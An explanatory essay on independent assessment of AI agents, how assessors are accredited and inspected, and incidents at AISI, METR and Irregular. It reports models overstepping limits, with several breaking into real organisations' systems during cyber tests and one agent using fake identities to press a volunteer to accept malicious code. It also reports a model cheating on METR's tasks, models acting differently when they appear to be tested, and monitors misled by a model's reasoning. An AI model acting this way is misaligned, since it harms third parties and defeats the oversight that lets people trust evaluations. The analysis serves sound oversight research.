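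The voluntary schemes come closest to covering the retailer's refund agent. California's law defines AI broadly enough to include it, and Connecticut's pilot covers whole systems, not just models. Under either scheme, the retailer could ask an IVO to test the agent with its tools and spending limits, if an IVO offers such tests and the retailer expects to benefit.

Kalkar and colleagues want the rules to cover everyday uses of AI like this one, but not to require outside assessment of every system. They want lawmakers to consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, how sensitive the data is and how independently the system acts. By these criteria, a refund agent with a £100 cap may not need a compulsory assessment. The case for requiring one is stronger if the agent can also read a million customers' addresses, because nobody can undo a leak.

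If the rules extended to operators, developers would also have to cooperate. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency could not supply it completely or on time. An audit law that applied only to the retailer could fail in the same way if the developer refused to answer questions about the model. The EU already makes developers of general-purpose models give technical information to companies that build on them, but this doesn't give outside assessors a right to inspect the model.

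### Should outside assessment be compulsory before the methods are ready?

The main argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to test agents reliably. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test's specific settings.

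If a law banned agents that failed to resist more than 5% of prompt injections, the result would depend mostly on who chose the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 would pass easily on single attacks from public competitions but fail badly against Anthropic's stronger automated attacker in coding. Developers would lobby for easy attacks, and once a weak test was in the law, replacing it could take years.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A company that has passed a weak compulsory test can tell a court or a customer that it did everything the law required. And if every developer needs an audit by the same date but few qualified firms exist, some will hire unqualified ones.

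An imperfect test can still be useful. Suppose 20 out of 100 agents have a serious flaw, and a test finds 60% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. Twelve flawed agents fail and eight of the 88 that pass are flawed, so a pass lowers the chance that an agent is flawed from 20% to about 9%. If the assessor is lenient and reports only half the flaws it finds, 14 of the 94 agents that pass are flawed, or about 15%. In this example, leniency removes more than half of the reduction in risk, so lawmakers have reason to make assessors more independent without waiting for better tests.

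The harm comes when people treat 9% as zero. A retailer that drops its refund cap because the agent passed could end up less secure than it would have been without the test.

Waiting also lets developers set the conditions for outside testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. A legal minimum of 20 business days would help evaluators whatever methods they use. Assessors may also be reluctant to train staff for a market that depends on a few developers' goodwill. In a poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, though this doesn't show whether such rules would work.

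It seems better to make some parts of an assessment compulsory now and others later. A law can already require developers to give assessors time and access, to let them publish what they could not assess, and to have them compare the company's records with its promises. None of this depends on knowing the best way to attack an agent. Illinois has started with records and access, and it exempts smaller companies, which might not be able to afford the cost. Laws should not set pass marks for resistance to attack until independent teams that test the same agent get roughly the same result.

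## Who checks the assessor?

Time and access help only if the assessor does the work properly. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and the testing company Irregular, all well-known outside assessors, disclosed serious failures of their own. One of these failures went unnoticed for about six months.

### What went wrong at three assessors

Irregular builds simulated computer networks and tests how well AI models can attack them. In a typical exercise, a model must break into an invented company and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access during these exercises, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Irregular's machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had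 broken into the real systems of three outside organisations. In four of the six, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database there.

Neither Anthropic, Irregular nor the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the incidents. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's test environment (OpenAI, 2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that a Meta model had compromised an outside organisation too. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

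Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its tests must usually be finished within 48 to 72 hours, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, mostly after hundreds of steps. The logs were also hard to monitor, since a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design. These are fair reasons for missing an attack in the logs, but they don't explain why nobody checked beforehand whether the machines could reach the internet.

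AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. The volunteer refused. AISI had no monitoring specific to the test, and its security staff noticed only on the fourth day, when general monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. They stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

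METR (2026) reports failures in its own security. In March, a researcher ran agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a login page that an AI had largely written. The login failed without warning and left the machine open to anyone. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key it used to reach a developer's models, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and produce many odd errors, and because the credits were free and had no spending limit.

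In May METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results, which included some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. Attackers had probed the same part of the system, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

Incidents like these give developers a stronger argument for restricting access. Developers have also begun to supervise the assessors. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then set conditions for resuming them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tells testers to confirm before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, make sure the task has a permitted solution, state the limits as instructions and monitor each run live. These rules are sensible, but under them the company being assessed decides whether its assessors are fit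 to work.

### A measurement that METR could not stand behind

An assessor can also follow its procedures and still get no usable result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

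| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Based on other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI shared, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

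### Accreditation, inspection and peer review

An accreditation body checks an assessor before clients rely on it. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, sets out the process. The assessor applies for accreditation in a particular kind of work, such as testing agents for prompt injection. The accreditation body reads its procedures, visits its offices and watches its staff at work. After the assessor has corrected any shortcomings, people who took no part in the visit decide whether to accredit it. The accreditation body then reviews samples of the assessor's work, reassesses the assessor at least every five years, and can narrow, suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

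Visits like these are good at finding missing procedures. A visitor who asked Irregular to show how it confirmed that its machines were offline might well have found the error. Watching a few test runs would almost certainly not have revealed it, because models so rarely attacked a real target.

The PCAOB inspects audit firms by reviewing audits they have already finished. It does this every year for firms that audit more than 100 US public companies, and at least every three years for the rest. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly those with a high risk of error and a few at random. They read the working papers, question the audit team and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB publishes the shortcomings it finds in individual audits without naming the client, but it keeps criticisms of the firm's general quality control private if the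 firm fixes the problems within a year.

There is reasonable evidence that inspection improves audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of US-listed companies. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared these auditors with auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and allowed less manipulation of earnings. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, as they would if they trusted the accounts more. Neither study measured audit quality directly, and the countries that barred inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits.

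Inspected firms also have a reason to find out which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had used leaked lists of planned PCAOB inspections. Some of the leaks came through former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. Inspectorates therefore need cooling-off periods as much as assessors do.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar nonprofit for AI, an "auditor of auditors" that sets standards, inspects audits and can fine auditors. Governments would approve its standards, and several might appoint its board so that no single government could capture it. Much of the board would come from outside the AI and audit industries. Brundage and colleagues also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings.

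Kalkar and colleagues propose an oversight body that would inspect assessors' work but do no assessments itself. It would examine some assessments at random, along with those where mistakes would matter most and those that had drawn credible complaints. An assessor whose conclusion lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would be barred from new work and could lose its designation. Each designation would cover only named kinds of work, so an assessor approved to test AI tutors would need a further check before taking on work involving cyberattacks.

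An overseer can credibly threaten to remove an assessor only if others can take over its work. When Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies in 2002, four large firms were left to audit most of the biggest companies, which made regulators warier of destroying another firm. Connecticut's pilot scheme allows no more than five assessors in total. Even a small market can withstand lesser penalties, such as suspending an assessor from a particular kind of work or making it pay for a repeat assessment.

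Peer review is cheaper because it needs no new institution. Before the PCAOB existed, the large American accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte completed a favourable review of Andersen around the end of 2001, just after Enron collapsed. A firm that expects its competitor to review it next year has a reason to be lenient, and reviewers trained in the same methods may miss the same problems.

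AI assessors have begun to review one another's failures. AISI intended to have METR review its July incident. METR has also signed an agreement to investigate the incidents in Irregular's test environment, initially for eight weeks. METR is probably as well qualified for this as anyone, but it receives some money from AISI.

### Measuring what an assessor misses

Inspectors can read an assessor's files without learning how many flaws it overlooked. An overseer can estimate this by planting flaws for the assessor to find. Suppose the overseer secretly adds 20 flaws to a copy of the retailer's agent, such as a refund tool that ignores the £100 cap on Sundays, and the assessor finds 14. Its estimated detection rate is 70%, but with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%. If it found 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%.

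The overseer can use the rate to estimate how many real flaws remain. If the assessor also found 21 real flaws, and those are as hard to find as the planted ones, the agent had about 30 in total (21/0.7), and about nine remain. The ends of the interval give totals of about 24 and 46, so the number remaining could be anywhere from about three to 25.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, since the person who plants them has to think of them first. Flaws that previously got past reviewers make a more realistic test. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the software company Figma tested its AI code reviewers on 66 real vulnerabilities from bug bounties, incidents and audits, and the combined system caught 50 of them (75.8%). However, tests on old flaws only measure how well a reviewer finds problems that somebody has already discovered.

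An overseer can also estimate the missing flaws without planting any, by having two teams search separately. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws, the other finds 24, and 12 are common to both. The first team found 12 of the second team's 24, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. Its own 30 are then about half of the total:

estimated total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60.

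Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so an estimated 18 remain undiscovered. Even counting only chance error, the 95% interval for the total number of flaws is wide, at roughly 42 to 75.

A more serious problem is that some flaws are easy for any team to find. Both teams find most of the easy ones, so their findings overlap heavily and they seem to have found nearly everything. In this invented example, each team has an 80% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one.

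| | Flaws | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Hard | 70 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 100 | 31 | 19.9 |

The estimated total is 31 × 31 / 19.9, or about 48. The teams have found about 42 different flaws between them, so the overseer would conclude that six remain, when 58 actually do. The error is worse if the teams use the same list of known attacks. If they instead specialise in different kinds of flaw, they overlap less and the estimate can be too high. The overseer should therefore hire teams with different methods, and usually treat the result as a minimum.

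Proficiency tests compare many assessors on the same problem. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisations that run them. An organiser might send ten teams identical copies of an agent with 20 planted flaws. If the teams find 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, a team that finds 5 is 3.5 standard deviations below the average. Laboratories usually treat a gap of more than 3 standard deviations as a failure. The organiser should also check the results against the list of planted flaws, because comparing the teams with one another won't reveal a flaw that they all missed.

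Assessors who know they are taking a test will probably try harder than usual. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding the tests in routine work where possible, so that assessors don't know which cases are real. For an agent security test, the organiser would need a convincing fake client, with an inbox, a payment system and a year of records. That is expensive, though faking a retailer and its agent would cost much less than faking a frontier developer.

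Finally, a second assessor can repeat the whole assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose this as an inspection method, provided the second assessor gets equivalent access. They also want overseers to measure how often auditors with the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Simple agreement can mislead here too. Suppose two assessors each fail 10 out of 100 agents, but only two agents fail both assessments. The assessors agree on 84 agents, but they would agree on 82 on average if each had chosen its ten failures at random.

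### A competent assessor can have an invalid method

An assessor could work carefully enough to pass all these checks and still reach a wrong conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish between showing that assessors can apply a method and showing that the method supports their claim. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it applied its usual method, noticed the cheating and reported how much it affected the result. METR would probably have done well on a proficiency test, but the tasks it used would still not have measured Sol.

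Assessment methods can fail when the model reacts to the test. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the request appeared to come from an AI company's employees. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, so an assessor can't tell from the reasoning whether that identity affected the answer.

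A test can also leave out the situation that matters. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not shown how Mythos 5 would behave on the real internet. None of them had given the model both a task with no permitted solution and mixed evidence about whether the environment was real. In a later simulation of such a task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is uncertain whether they would act the same way on the real internet.

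Before anyone relies on a security test for agents like the retailer's, its designers would need to establish several things:

- how many known flaws it detects, and how often it reports a flaw that isn't there
- whether independent teams get similar results from the same agent
- whether the agent behaves the same way when it has no sign that it is in a test
- how capable an agent can become before the test stops working
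- whether agents that do badly in the test also suffer more successful attacks in real use.

Checking whether scores predict theft matters most and takes longest. Researchers could test 200 retailers' agents, follow them for a year and compare how much attackers stole from the worst-scoring quarter and the best-scoring quarter. If the amounts were the same, the test would not be measuring security in use, however consistently assessors applied it. The study would have to account for attackers' preference for large retailers. By the time it ended, most of the agents would be running on new models.

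Other safety-critical fields check whether their assessment methods are valid. US nuclear regulators expect companies to compare computer models of reactor accidents with experiments. Kalkar and colleagues note that AI does not yet have institutions for establishing which methods are valid, and they want assessors to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. METR has done similar work on a small scale by reviewing the methods OpenAI used to test its open-weight gpt-oss models.

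### AI systems as judges and analysts

Assessors increasingly have to use AI to read the evidence because there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's first search for its incidents with AI agents missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access, and staff discovered them only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

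Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but proves little. A reviewer that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). Anthropic also knew about these incidents beforehand and may have designed the search around them. If people read a random sample of 3,000 transcripts that the first scan rejected and found nothing, up to about 0.1% of the rejected transcripts, or roughly 470,000, could still contain an incident. Hiding a few hundred realistic fake incidents among the transcripts would measure the reviewer's detection rate far better.

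At this scale, even a low error rate would also produce many false alarms. If Claude wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless transcripts, it would raise about 920 false alarms across 9.2 million transcripts, and people would have to find four real incidents among them. Figma's reviewers had a similar problem, according to tl;dr sec. At first, only 15% of the problems they flagged were real. The share rose to 80% after staff labelled eight weeks of false alarms by hand.

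An AI judge can also be misled by the reasoning of the agent it is judging. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated. People at Anthropic had made much the same mistake in July, when they described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September they had withdrawn that conclusion. In a separate case, human reviewers at Anthropic wrongly dismissed warnings from automated monitors about flawed training tasks, so adding human review does not always make an assessment more accurate.

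AI judges may also favour their own work. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of nine AI judges with those of human experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically rated their own answers too highly, and also favoured other models from the same developer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when a strong model's answer was wrong, the model was especially likely to prefer it anyway. Both studies tested models that are now old, and both concerned answers to questions rather than records of attacks. These findings are still a good reason not to let Claude alone decide whether Claude misbehaved.

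A second judge from another developer helps if it makes different mistakes. Figma runs tools from Anthropic and OpenAI side by side because they catch different bugs. An assessor can also correct for a judge's known errors. Suppose people check a sample of the judge's decisions on attacks against the retailer's agent. They find that it recognises 80% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 3% of failed ones as successes. If the judge reports a success rate of 6%, the corrected rate is

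(0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 3.9%.

The correction works only while those error rates hold. A new agent that argues its case more persuasively could change them without anyone noticing.

### Who checks the checker of the checker?

If an oversight body checks the assessor, somebody has to check the oversight body, and that person may need checking too. This could go on forever, but each further layer has fewer failures left to catch. Suppose 100 serious failures occur and each layer catches 70% of those that reach it. The first layer catches 70, the second 21, the third about six and the fourth about two. At some point another layer would catch too few failures to be worth adding.

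The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If ten of the 100 failures depend on an assumption that everybody shares, adding layers will not catch them. Anthropic and Irregular each assumed that the other understood the internet settings, and an overseer who read their paperwork might have assumed the same.

The claim at each layer can also be narrower than the one below it, and so easier to check. The retailer says its agent is secure. The assessor says only that 1,000 attacks on a certain version produced no refunds. The accreditation body says that the assessor has competent staff and follows its procedures. The accreditation body's own reviewer says that the body carried out its required visits, which an outsider could confirm from a visitors' book.

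But narrow claims can all be true and still not cover the failure that occurs. METR's SOC 2 Type I certification covered only the design of its controls. In February, METR (2026) described strict controls, including a rule that restricted most services to approved devices. A month later, an attacker stole the key from a researcher's personal cloud machine, where those controls did not apply.

Assessors can check one another, which avoids an endless chain of assessors. Accreditation bodies in different countries already do this, and a failure at one can damage the standing of the rest. Something similar happened by accident in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic's findings led Irregular to warn OpenAI. Competitors have good reason to look for one another's mistakes but less reason to report a mistake they share. The Deloitte review of Andersen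 shows how mutual checks can fail when all the members depend on the group's reputation.

Public evidence lets outsiders help check assessors. The researcher who found METR's exposed database needed no accreditation, only something to examine and a way to report it. But the assessor decides how much evidence to publish. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey said of Irregular's account, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader" (The Record, *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Irregular didn't give the total number of incidents or the dates of its corrections, while AISI named the models, counted the actions and published a technical report. Assessors can't publish everything, though, because transcripts may contain victims' passwords or working attacks.

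Whistleblowers can reveal what an assessor or a company has left out. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to insiders who report serious omissions or deception, which could help offset the risk to their careers. But insiders can report only the problems they know about. Apparently nobody at Irregular or Anthropic knew, so a bounty would not have produced a report in that case.

The threat of a lawsuit gives an assessor a reason to be careful, even when nobody is watching it day to day. But legal liability works only if the victim discovers the harm, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed that Claude had broken in. The assessor must also be able to pay. Most assessors have far less money than the developers they assess, and a mistake in testing a leading model could cost more than the firm is worth. Unlimited liability might also drive careful assessors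 away from the most dangerous systems, which is a reason for the safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose. But a court would probably need another assessor's help to decide whether the first had followed good practice and so deserved that protection.
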